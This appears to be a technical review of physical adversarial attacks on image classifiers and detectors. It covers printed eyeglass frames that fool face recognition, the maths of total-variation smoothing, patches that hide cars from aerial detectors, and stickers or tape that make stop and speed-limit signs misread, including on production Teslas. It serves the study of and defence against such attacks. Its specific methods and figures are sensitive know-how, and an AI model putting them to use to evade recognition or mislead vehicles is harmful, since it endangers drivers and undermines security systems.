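If the pixel matches any colour in P, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. The score of the whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores, so shuffling the pixels doesn't change it, just as shuffling doesn't change an Lp norm.

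Because the penalty multiplies a pixel's distances to all 30 printable colours, it acts strongly on colours far from most of the palette and hardly at all on many others. With colour values between 0 and 1, a pixel at a distance of 0.5 from all 30 colours scores about one billionth, although it matches none of them. At a distance of 1.2 from all of them, it scores about 237. *DOEPatch* (2023) instead uses the distance to the nearest printable colour, which grows steadily as a pixel moves away from that colour.

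The group also measured how the printer shifted colours, and replaced each intended colour with the one that printed closest to it. They then printed the frames on glossy photo paper for about 22 cents a pair, cut them out and fixed them to ordinary glasses.

### Three people wearing the frames

Three of the authors tested the frames in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They kept a neutral expression and changed their pose slightly. Each goal and network had its own frames, and each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. The success rate is the share of photographs that the network misidentified as intended. The last column counts an impersonation only if the target's probability exceeded the threshold the group judged suitable for a working system. This threshold was 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

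| People known to the network | Wearer | Dodging | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | Second author | 97.2% | First author | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | First author, larger frames | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
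| 143 | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

With frames of the usual size, none of the first author's photographs fooled the ten-person network. Frames covering 10% of the image raised his dodging rate to 80%, but they were more conspicuous. The group suspected that the network associated glasses with him, because he was the only person who wore them in its training photographs.

The wearers had no frames on in the comparison photographs, so the dodging results do not separate the effect of the pattern from that of wearing bold glasses. Bold glasses alone could have a considerable effect. In tests on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, randomly coloured glasses added to image files were enough to dodge recognition for several images. The impersonation results are better evidence that the pattern matters, since covering part of a face would not normally make it resemble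 one chosen person.

The group also tested a black-box attack on Face++. They randomly generated 25 pairs of glasses with smooth colour variations and improved them using only the service's scores. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. They did not print these glasses.

For the 2019 paper, the same three people repeated the physical test of the original method while moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. Across four networks, the average success rate was 67% for dodging and 31% for impersonation. The first author dodged in 0% of video frames against three networks and 36% against the fourth, while the other two wearers dodged in 82 to 100%. Sharif and colleagues also tested a new method, in which a neural network learns to produce frames that resemble real designs. The new method reached 97% for dodging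 and 70% for impersonation. The impersonation comparison favours the new method, because Sharif and colleagues had replaced some targets after it failed on them.

Later attackers used other things that people wear on their faces. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) treats the frames as the foundation of physical attacks on face recognition and lists printed masks and medical bandages among their successors.

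### What total variation measures

The TV penalty comes from image restoration. Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009), in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*, credit it to a 1992 paper by Rudin, Osher and Fatemi, who wanted to remove noise from pictures without blurring the edges of objects. Their method was to find an image that is close to the noisy one but has low total variation.

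Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, brought the penalty to neural networks. They tried to reconstruct a picture from the numbers that a network computes from it. Many different pictures, some of them meaningless to a person, can produce nearly the same numbers, so they added a TV term to steer the search towards images made of flat patches. Sharif's group cited this work and used the formula

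TV(r) = Σ √[(rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

which compares each pixel with the next one in each of the two directions and adds up the results. For a colour image, Mahendran and Vedaldi apply the formula to each colour channel and add the totals.

Sharif and colleagues gave two reasons for using the total variation penalty. Natural images consist of patches where colours change only gradually, so a smooth pattern should look less suspicious. Cameras are also unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately. *DAP* (2023), a patch attack on person detectors, repeats both reasons.

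Small grids of black and white pixels show what the penalty adds to a per-pixel limit. Each of these has eight black pixels (B) and eight white ones (W):

```
Checkerboard     Stripes          Two halves
B W B W          B W B W          B B W W
W B W B          B W B W          B B W W
B W B W          B W B W          B B W W
W B W B          B W B W          B B W W
```

A 4 by 4 grid has 12 horizontal pairs of neighbours and 12 vertical pairs. If black is 0 and white is 1, the simplest version of TV is the number of pairs whose colours differ. That number is 24 for the checkerboard, 12 for the stripes (all the horizontal pairs), and 4 for the two halves (the pairs along the central boundary).

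| Grid | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Unequal pairs | TV by the square-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 8 | 2.8 | 1 | 24 | 18.7 |
| Stripes | 8 | 2.8 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Two halves | 8 | 2.8 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Each norm measures the difference between a grid and an all-white one, and has the same value for all three grids. The square-root formula gives the checkerboard a lower total than the pair count does because it combines a pixel's two differences into √2 instead of adding them to get 2. Both methods rank the grids in the same order.

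Chambolle and colleagues show that a penalty on the sum of squared pixel values (the squared L2 norm) did not smooth a noisy picture of a white square at all.

### Why the penalty favours compact regions

Suppose a pattern consists of one flat shape on a flat background, with a difference c between their colours. Neighbouring pixels differ only where one lies inside the shape and the other outside. Each such pair sits on one pixel side of the outline and adds c to the pair count, so

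TV = c × perimeter

Chambolle and colleagues state the corresponding result for continuous images: the TV of a shape with value 1 on a background of 0 equals its perimeter, excluding any part along the image border. On a pixel grid, the pair count overstates the length of a diagonal edge because it measures the edge as a staircase. The square-root formula partly corrects this error.

For a given area and contrast, the total variation penalty is therefore lowest for the pattern with the shortest outline. For example, 64 black pixels have a total perimeter of 32 if they form one 8 by 8 square, 64 if they form four separate 4 by 4 squares, and 256 if they are scattered as isolated pixels.

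The formula also explains which features survive the optimisation. Take a k by k square in an otherwise flat pattern. Increasing its contrast by a small amount δ adds 4kδ to the TV. With a penalty weight κ, this costs the attacker 4kκδ. If each of the k² pixels lowers the misclassification loss by g per unit of change on average, the attacker gains k²gδ. The square is worth having only if

g > 4κ / k

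An isolated pixel must contribute more than 4κ, but the pixels in a 10 by 10 square need to contribute only 0.4κ each. The penalty therefore removes speckle first and leaves broad areas where changing many pixels in the same direction helps the attack.

The TV penalty also lowers contrast. Chambolle and colleagues consider a one-dimensional image of length 1, with brightness 0 on the left half and 1 on the right. They find the function that minimises λ times its TV plus its squared distance from the original. For λ below 0.5, the solution is λ on the left half and 1 − λ on the right. With λ = 0.1, the brightness steps from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1, but the step is equally sharp and in the same place. At λ = 0.5 or more, the step disappears and the brightness is 0.5 everywhere. These numbers do not carry over to a patch, because an attacker's loss is more complicated than a squared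 distance, but reducing contrast still lowers the penalty.

### Squared differences and blurred edges

Some papers use the name total variation for a sum of squared differences, which affects edges differently. Mahendran and Vedaldi cover both versions by raising each pixel's difference to a power β. The ordinary formula has β = 1 and the squared version has β = 2. If a difference c between two areas is spread over n equal steps, each step is c/n, and the cost of crossing the edge is

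n × (c/n)^β = c^β × n^(1 − β)

| Width of the transition | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 steps | 1 | 1/4 |
| 8 steps | 1 | 1/8 |

The table sets c to 1. A sharp edge and a gradual one have the same penalty when β = 1, but when β = 2, spreading the edge over n steps reduces the penalty to 1/n, which favors blur. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw this in their reconstructions, which looked washed out at β = 2.

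They still preferred a β above 1, because at β = 1 their reconstructions contained isolated spikes. Networks discard some positions as they shrink an image, and the search concentrated sharp changes around the positions that remained. A spike has a short outline, so it adds little to the penalty relative to what it gains when a few pixels have a large effect. The same could happen in an attack, since a change to a single pixel remains despite the penalty whenever its contribution exceeds 4κ.

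*Attack Anything* (2024), which places adversarial patterns in the background of a scene, uses the squared version and calls it total variation. The penalty did not smooth the joins between patches that the attack had combined into a larger pattern, so the method gives pixels near a join more weight. *TACO* (2024), a camouflage attack for trucks, adds up the squared differences between each pixel and all the others in a surrounding square. A larger square smooths over a greater distance. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) compares each pixel with its eight nearest neighbours.

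For a physical attack, β = 1 suits a design made of stickers or tape, which have sharp edges. Blurred edges cannot be cut from a sheet of single-coloured material, though an inkjet printer can print them and a distant camera may record them more easily than sharp ones.

### How well the two reasons hold up

Sharif's group did not test the printed frames without the TV term, so their results cannot show how much it contributed. Other researchers still relied on the eyeglass paper when they adopted the term. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) cited it in *Adversarial Camouflage* to support using a smoothness term in physical attacks, but noted that the term does little for concealment when the surfaces involved are already smooth.

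Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, compared eyeglass patterns for impersonation made with and without the TV penalty. They added each pattern to a photograph of a face, printed the whole photograph and recorded it with a camera, so nobody wore the glasses. The ordinary TV penalty halved the patterns' average TV, from 39.3 to 19.4, but it also lowered white-box success in image files. When they printed only patterns that had worked as files, the average success rate over four attack algorithms was 30% without the penalty and 36% with it. Nearly all of this gain came from two algorithms, and the gain for the other two was one percentage point or less. They printed only ten patterns for each combination of settings, so these results support a modest benefit at most.

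Singh and colleagues attributed the losses in image files to a penalty that restricts every pixel from the first step. Their version ignores a pair of neighbouring pixels until both have moved beyond a set distance from their starting colour. It gave almost the same smoothness, with an average TV of 20.9, and a printed success rate of 39%. They also argued that the ordinary penalty makes a small smooth area of a very different colour unfeasible inside a patch. That claim seems too strong, because under the perimeter formula the penalty for such an area is its contrast times the length of its outline, and a low enough weight allows it.

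Smoothing may also have effects unrelated to printing. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial face-recognition camera with patches shown on a phone screen held near the user's mouth. They dropped the TV penalty from one version because they reasoned that patches need less smoothing on a screen than in print. The version without the penalty succeeded in 48% of trials, and the smoothed version in 56%. The smoothed version was also slightly stronger against two other recognition systems. This contradicts the paper's statement that removing the penalty improves transfer to unknown systems, but with five volunteers the difference could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues found the reverse in image files, where the ordinary penalty reduced average black-box success by more than a third.

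The idea that smooth frames look natural has less support. In the 2019 study, participants judged 61% of real eyeglass designs to be real, but only 34% of the frames that the original method had produced for physical use. The figure was 31% when the attack ignored smoothness and printability, so the two penalties hardly changed how real the frames looked to people. Mahendran and Vedaldi had themselves noted that values of β below 1 match the statistics of natural images better than TV does.

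The evidence for printability is clearer. The 2019 group used a statistical model to relate each photograph's success to head pose, lighting, the network and the frames' non-printability. In this model, the odds of success with the least printable frames in the sample were about a third of those with the most printable. But the group did not vary printability independently of the rest of the design, so other differences between the frames may have contributed.

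### What the penalty leaves open

TV is a weighted term in the objective, so the optimiser can keep any amount of fine detail if that detail reduces the rest of the loss by more than it increases the weighted TV term. The weight is also hard to compare between papers, because Sharif's formula adds up the differences over all pixels, while *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) averages them. For frames of 3,260 pixels, the sum is 3,260 times the average, so the same weight smooths the pattern far more in Sharif's formula.

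A low TV does not guarantee flat regions either. If the columns of a 4 by 4 grid have the values 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, each row contains three differences of ⅓, so the total is 4, the same as for the grid with two flat halves. Anyone could cut out the two halves, but the gradual shading needs a printer. The penalty also does not limit the number of regions. Four separate 4 by 4 squares have twice the TV of one 8 by 8 square, but the attacker will still choose them if they mislead the network well enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

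None of this was a problem for the eyeglass frames, because the printer could reproduce thousands of slightly different colours in one pass and the only shape to cut was the outline of the frames, chosen in advance. An attacker using a few pieces of tape has to set the number, shapes and colours of the regions as part of the design, instead of relying on a penalty to produce them.

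## Aerial vehicle patches trained with different amounts of smoothing

A patch's smoothness depends on the weight of its TV term, and most attackers use only one weight. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Jung Heum Woo and Eun-Kyu Lee trained the same patch with seven weights, from no smoothing to so much that the patch was almost a single colour. They tested these patches only in image files, but other groups have compared smoothed and unsmoothed patterns in front of a camera.

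### Patches on and around a car

The target was YOLOv3, a detector that gives every box it proposes an object score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the box contains an object. Woo and Lee trained it to find cars in overhead photographs. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had designed the attack for two positions. One patch lies on the car's roof and measures 200 by 160 pixels, or 119 by 84 centimetres in print. The other surrounds the car on three sides with strips of 400 by 25 pixels, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide in print. The strips are more convenient because a driver can park between them.

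For both positions, software adjusts every pixel of the patch to minimise

highest object score in the image + 0.01 · NPS + γ · TV

where γ is the weight that Woo and Lee varied. The TV formula is the square-root one from the eyeglass attack. During training, the software also changes the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast at random. For the comparison of weights, it added weather effects such as rain and fog as well.

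Woo and Lee measured success with Du's average objectness reduction rate (AORR). If the detector gives a car a score of s in the clean image and s′ once the patch is there, then

AORR = average of (s − s′) / s

over all the cars in the test images. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts as 50%. The measure does not show whether the detector misses the car, which depends on the confidence threshold. Du and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5. A car that scored 0.95 would still be above it after a reduction of 33%, with a score of 0.63, and far below it after a reduction of 81%, with a score of 0.18.

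### Results for seven weights

The comparison used the strips around the car, which software inserted into photographs of a street taken from a height of about 40 metres.

| γ | AORR, ordinary images | AORR, images with weather effects | Highest possible average TV (colour scale of 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.18% | 36.76% | no limit |
| 1 | 80.79% | 71.32% | 255 |
| 2.5 | 79.37% | 71.80% | 102 |
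| 4 | 76.23% | 69.17% | 64 |
| 5.5 | 72.54% | 66.72% | 46 |
| 20 | 53.52% | 56.26% | 13 |
| 40 | 47.19% | 53.23% | 6 |

The last column is derived from the objective. A patch in one printable colour has no TV or NPS penalty, and the object score cannot exceed 1, so the total for the best patch is at most 1 and its average TV is at most 1/γ. This bound assumes that the software averages TV over the patch. The published formula sums it, but a weight of 1 would then make the patch almost uniform in colour, and the published example for that weight is full of fine, varied colours.

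The difference between weights of 1 and 2.5 is too small to mean much. Woo and Lee report a single run for each weight, but comparing their results with those of Du and colleagues, who trained the same kinds of patch with γ at 2.5, gives some idea of the variation. The two groups' AORR values differ by 1.4 points for the roof patch, 4.1 for the strips and 6.4 for a roof patch trained with weather effects. The 48-point jump between weights of 0 and 1 is far larger than these differences, and so is the decline at 20 and 40.

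At a smoothing weight of 40, the strips are three long rectangles of nearly one colour, which is close to a region-level perturbation. They still did better than both the unsmoothed strips and a control of random colours, which had an AORR of 20.65%. The nearly plain strips kept 44% of the best patch's advantage over that control. Woo and Lee did not test plain strips in an arbitrary colour, so it is unclear how much of this advantage came from the optimised colour, from the faint pattern that remained, or from having any uniform border around the car.

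The ranking of patches could also depend on the measure used. For patches trained with γ at 2.5, Woo and Lee report mean average precision, which reflects how well the detector finds cars overall. It was 56.2% on clean images and 27.3% with random strips. Strips trained with weather effects reduced it to 4.9%, and strips trained without them reduced it to 7.5%. By AORR, the strips trained without weather effects were stronger, at 85.5% compared with 79.4%. The order reverses in the same way for every patch position tested, so Woo and Lee's conclusion that weather training does not help holds only for AORR. They don't report mean average precision for the other weights, whose ranking might also change under that measure.

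### Why the unsmoothed patch did badly

The results in the table must come from the digital training or testing, because nobody printed or photographed those patches. Woo and Lee write that with too small a weight, the patch "lacks sufficient structural regularity for stable physical deployment", but that cannot explain these results.

With a perfect optimiser, a smoothness penalty could not improve the attack on the training images, because the best patch at γ = 0 already has the lowest possible total for the other two terms. The decline from a weight of 1 to 40 fits this, but the rise from 0 to 1 does not. The optimiser may have stopped far from the best patch, the patch may have overfitted its training images, or lowering the highest score in each image may have done little for the average over all cars. The object scores on the training images would help distinguish these explanations,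 but Woo and Lee do not report them.

Resizing is the most likely explanation, though this is an inference. The software shrinks the pattern to the size of the strip beside the car, pastes it in and then shrinks the whole image to 256 by 256 pixels. A strip 400 pixels long would not fit into such an image at full resolution, even along the diagonal. If a car 4.5 metres long is 40 pixels long in the final image, each pixel covers about 11 centimetres of road, or a block of 14 by 14 patch pixels, and the whole strip is less than two pixels wide.

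If the software averages each block, training adjusts all the pixels in it alike, and much of the random noise from which the patch started remains. If it samples only a few pixels from each block, each training step adjusts only those, and the next step, at another size and angle, adjusts different ones. In either case, TV spreads each adjustment to the neighbouring pixels, so a block behaves more like a single variable. This should make the search easier and reduce overfitting, which is a risk because one strip has 30,000 colour values and Du and colleagues had only 780 training images of the street.

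A different attack provides some support for this. In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, Lei, Jiang and colleagues added a filter that encouraged the patch to rely on low frequencies, which survive resizing better. In tests on image files, the filter raised the success rate (the share of people the detector missed) from 83.0% to 87.2% for small figures and from 92.5% to 96.4% for medium ones. It made no real difference for large figures, whose patches had shrunk least.

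In Singh and colleagues' tests on image files, ordinary TV reduced the white-box success of eyeglass patterns, the opposite of Woo and Lee's result. But Singh and colleagues fitted each pattern to a single photograph, so the glasses always covered the same pixels. The aerial patch had to work on many cars and at different sizes, so smoothing could help it more.

### Printed patches

Woo and Lee's paper also has a table of results for printed patches. It cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven values and the total numbers of video frames match theirs. So these tests evidently used the earlier patches, trained with γ at 2.5 and without weather effects. Woo and Lee did not repeat their comparison of weights using printed patches.

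Du and colleagues printed the patches on coated paper and filmed two cars parked in the sun, from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone. They divided the average object score with the patch by the average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. In the street, the ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.343 for the roof patches and from 0.429 to 0.748 for the strips, although the strips had been the stronger design in image files. The next table gives the reduction in object score, which for printed patches is one minus the ratio.

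| Test | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Image files, all cars | 71% | 81% |
| Printed, grey car | 75% | 57% |
| Printed, white car | 72% | 25% |

The roof patch was no less effective when printed than in image files. On the white car, the printed strips did little better than random strips in image files, which produced a 22% reduction. Du and colleagues didn't print any random patches, so some of the effect in every printed test may come from covering part of the scene.

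Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which software can set precisely but people laying paper on a road cannot. A roof patch moves with the car, so its relative position stays fixed. The strips' narrowness may also have contributed, because blur mixes a narrow strip with the road on both sides. The roof patch was not reliable everywhere. In a car park filmed from 60 metres, its ratio was 0.208 on a blue car in the shade, 0.509 on a grey car in the sun and 0.746 on a white car in the sun.

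The closest evidence on how the smoothing weight affects patterns captured by a camera comes from attacks that use the background. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed 18 model aircraft on adversarial backgrounds and tested TV weights of 0, 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150 against the detector SSD. They chose 1.5. They argue that a pattern may lose its effect when photographed if it has too little smoothing, and becomes too simple to mislead the detector if it has too much. Woo and Lee describe the same trade-off, though the two sets of weights are not comparable.

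*Attack Anything*, a later paper from the same group, contains a more striking comparison. The group showed the background on an LED screen and filmed ordinary objects in front of it. By default, the object was a bottle and the detector was YOLOv5. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector found the object at several confidence thresholds.

| Confidence threshold | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
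|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 76.2% | 57.3% | 42.0% | 32.2% | 18.5% |
| With smoothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In *Attack Anything*, random noise on the screen left the detection rate at 81 to 93% for the five sizes of YOLOv5, at a threshold of 0.25. The unsmoothed pattern therefore had some effect, but the smoothed one was much stronger. The comparison covers one set-up and two settings, so it supports using some smoothing but does not show how much. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports that patches trained without TV were noisy and less robust in physical use.

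### Changing the penalty itself

Singh and colleagues used a delayed penalty, which counts the difference between two neighbouring pixels only once both have moved far enough from their starting colour. When the attacks were printed, this penalty gave higher success rates than ordinary TV for three of the four attack algorithms. For the fourth, its success rate was 39%, compared with 45% for ordinary TV.

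The rule does not penalise the border between a changed area and its unchanged surroundings, so a flat shape incurs no penalty, whatever its perimeter. Neither does a checkerboard in which every second pixel keeps its starting colour, although a camera would average out the pattern. This gap in the rule seems to have had little effect on the optimisation, since the finished patterns were almost as smooth as those trained with the ordinary penalty.

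The eight-neighbour version used by Lei and colleagues is

TV₈ = Σ √[sum of the squared differences from the eight neighbours]

They expected this to smooth the patch better, but did not test the change separately. The table shows its calculated effect on simple black and white patterns, with both formulas scaled so that a straight horizontal or vertical edge counts as 1 per pixel of its length.

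| Pattern | Two neighbours | Eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal edge, per pixel of length | 1 or 1.41, depending on its direction | 1.12 |
| Stripes one pixel wide, per pixel of area | 1 | 0.71 |
| Checkerboard, per pixel of area | 1.41 | 0.58 |

The eight-neighbour version treats edges in different directions more evenly than the ordinary formula. However, when both penalise a straight edge equally, the eight-neighbour version penalises the finest patterns less. Any extra smoothing in the finished patch would have to come from a larger weight, which could also be used with the ordinary formula.

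The extra weight at joins in *Attack Anything* is for a background divided into a grid, for example of 16 tiles, with alternate tiles trained against two different detectors. The group multiplied the penalty near a join by

w = D / distance from the join

for pixels closer than a chosen distance D. With D set to 8 pixels, the weight is 1 far from the join, 2 at a distance of four pixels and 8 at a distance of one. On the join itself, it is also 8.

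The group then found that their patterns were smooth in only one direction, and added a "bi-directional" version that counts each difference both ways, as (a − b)² + (b − a)². These two squares are equal, so the published formula just doubles the penalty. The improvement they show must come from the higher weight or from some detail of the software. The LED test also does not separate the effect of the extra weight at the joins from the effect of ordinary smoothing.

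When the smoothing is applied during training may also matter. Lei and colleagues used their frequency filter only in the first seven rounds. They report that keeping it on throughout training lowered overall success from 93.7% to 88.0%, below the 91.1% achieved without the filter. This result is doubtful because the paper gives almost exactly the same figures for a different test, which applied JPEG compression to the patch.

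### Keeping the weight small

Some attackers give smoothness very little weight. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) trained patches to hide a person from six detectors and from five vision-language models, which were given an image and a written request and returned box coordinates. They weighted TV and NPS at 0.01 each, which they considered enough to keep the patch printable without weakening the attack.

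Their total variation (TV) is the average difference between neighbouring colour values, on a scale of 0 to 1, and the term adds at most 0.01 to the objective. For a detector that outputs a confidence score, any fine detail that lowers the score by more than 0.01 therefore improves the objective. The patches trained against detectors did contain fine patterns, and those trained against vision-language models had features that resembled text.

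Liang and colleagues tested the patches in image files. As a control, they counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square the same size as the patch. The patches caused the model to miss or misplace the person in 18 to 78% of these images for the detectors and 9 to 58% for the vision-language models. Liang and colleagues did not compare different smoothness weights, so the results do not show that the weight they used, 0.01, was the best choice.

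Woo and Lee's results do not settle this either, because they tested no weight between 0 and 1. The patches in the two attacks also shrink by very different amounts. Liang and colleagues' patch is 160 pixels wide, and software resizes it to half the shorter side of the box around the person. If that box is 200 pixels wide, the patch is 100 pixels wide and keeps most of its detail. In the aerial example above, each block of 14 by 14 patch pixels became one pixel. A weight that is enough for a patch on a nearby person could be too small for one filmed from a rooftop. Liang and colleagues did not print their patches, so it is also unknown whether so little smoothing would be enough for a printed patch at close range.

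## Stickers and tape on road signs

A road sign is flat, has only a few colours and often carries stickers or graffiti that drivers ignore. Attackers can therefore work at different levels of detail, from a full-size print in which every pixel has its own colour to a single strip of tape. Researchers have also tried sign attacks on production cars, but most of the attacks failed.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). RP2 first uses a pixel-level search to find where a sign is most sensitive, then confines the perturbation to sticker-shaped areas there. Later attacks often use RP2 as a baseline. One such attack searches for single-colour patches using only the model's outputs.

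### Finding the sensitive areas

RP2 minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), target)

where δ is the perturbation and M is a mask, with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros elsewhere. J is the loss for the attacker's target label, as in the eyeglass attack. The average runs over many images xᵢ of the sign, including real photographs from different distances and angles and versions with artificial crops and changes in brightness. Tᵢ shifts and rotates the perturbation to match the sign in each image.

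The attacker first optimises the perturbation using the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and a mask that covers the whole sign. Most of the change ends up in a few places. The attacker uses their locations to choose a smaller mask shaped like stickers or graffiti, then runs the optimisation again with the L2 norm.

Each unit of change to a pixel adds the same amount to the L1 norm, however much that pixel has already changed. The attack with the smallest L1 norm therefore concentrates its changes where each unit has the most effect. The L2 norm squares the changes, so the first small change to a pixel adds very little and later ones add more. The attack with the smallest L2 norm therefore spreads its changes out. Suppose each unit of change moves the classifier's output by 3 at pixel A and by 1 at pixel B, and the attack needs to move it by 6. The smallest attack under L1 changes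 only A, by 2 units, while the smallest under L2 changes A by 1.8 and B by 0.6.

| Changes that move the output by 6 | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| A by 2, B by 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A by 1.8, B by 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Changing only A gives the lowest L1 norm, while the mixture gives the lowest L2 norm. On a real network, an L1 search ends with a small set of pixels instead of one, because colours have limits and a pixel's effect varies as the image changes.

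Like the other Lp norms, L1 does not favour neighbouring pixels, so the connected shape comes from the mask, which a person chooses. Each pixel's colour inside the mask is still a separate variable, as in the eyeglass frames.

The non-printability score also differs slightly from the one used for the frames. It counts each distinct colour once, however many pixels share it, which in principle favours a sticker with few colours. But gradient-based optimisation can't directly reduce the number of colours, so the effect may be small. The stickers in the group's main test were black and white.

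### Posters and stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate.

The stationary tests used photographs of each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave it the attacker's chosen label and had recognised the clean sign from the same position. The drive-by tests used video filmed from a car that approached the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame.

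| Perturbation | Classifier | Intended error | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Poster with a changed right-turn arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |
| Stickers imitating written graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers imitating abstract art | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers imitating abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

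The stop-sign poster was a pixel-level perturbation, with faint changes across the whole sign, and it worked at least as well as any of the stickers. In the stationary tests, the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was 81% for the poster and 62% for the abstract stickers. The stickers were somewhat less reliable, but they can be added to an existing sign, whereas the poster replaces the sign's whole face.

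The faint, detailed pattern still worked at 40 feet. The training photographs covered a range of distances, so optimisation was unlikely to produce a pattern that relied on detail visible only from close up. The group also cropped each photograph to the sign before software resized it for the classifier, which removes much of the difference between a near sign and a far one. The graffiti stickers worked in all seven positions from 15 feet outwards, and their five failures were all at 5 or 10 feet.

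Cropping the images by hand also made the test easier, because it matched them to those used to design the attack. With a partly random crop that kept most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the intended label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) overstates the result by describing the altered sign as confusing an autonomous vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint". The tests did not involve an autonomous vehicle, and the graffiti stickers failed in a third of the positions.

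As with the eyeglass frames, the targeted errors suggest that the stickers did more than cover part of the sign. But there was no size-matched control, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the optimised colours and how much from the placement.

Stickers can also cause classifiers to mislabel household objects. The classifier Inception v3 labelled a microwave with stickers on it as a phone in 90% of photographs, and a coffee mug with stickers on it as a cash machine in 71%.

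### Adapting the attack to detectors

The signs that two standard detectors still recognised in October 2017 came from this group, which had shared its data with the sceptics. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then changed the method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) so that a detector would miss the stop sign altogether. During training they moved and rotated the sign at random within the scene, because perturbations had stopped working as soon as the sign left its original position.

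They also replaced the Lp norm with total variation. In early trials, the norm had produced very pixelated patterns that worked less well as the camera moved away. Total variation gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away. They published no figures for this comparison, so it is only weak evidence for smoothing.

The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign, in videos starting 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. The group designed the attack on YOLO v2, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred.

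| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Stickers nearly matched the poster on YOLO v2 but transferred much less well. They did especially poorly when part of the sign was outside the picture, probably because a sticker could then be out of view, while some of the poster's pattern always stayed visible. The study gives no miss rate for clean signs filmed in the same way, so some of the misses may not have been caused by the attack.

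### From four stickers to one strip of tape

Evidence from cars on sale soon appeared. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes speed limit signs that consistently misled one commercial car system in real driving conditions, and presents this as the first success against a commercial classifier. The more famous case came in February 2020, when the security company McAfee published *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*.

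The McAfee team first reproduced academic attacks on stop signs, using its own classifier and a webcam. It then switched to speed limit signs because cars at the time did not use stop signs to control any automatic function. The classifier worked well on partly covered signs and signs with randomly placed stickers, but stickers computed to fool it could make it misclassify a 35 mph sign as 45 mph.

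The team then showed a sign with computed stickers to two Teslas, a Model S and a Model X from 2016, both with a Mobileye camera system that used the EyeQ3 chip. The attack worked almost immediately, but the car displayed 85. To find out how many stickers were necessary, the team removed them one at a time, from four to one, and the error persisted. In the end, a short strip of black tape on the digit 3 was enough.

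This result suggests that the car's error did not depend on the pattern computed for the webcam classifier. Fooling that classifier had taken several stickers in particular places, and in the published example it classified the sign as 45. The car's camera system read 35 as 85 after a single plain piece of tape was added to the 3.

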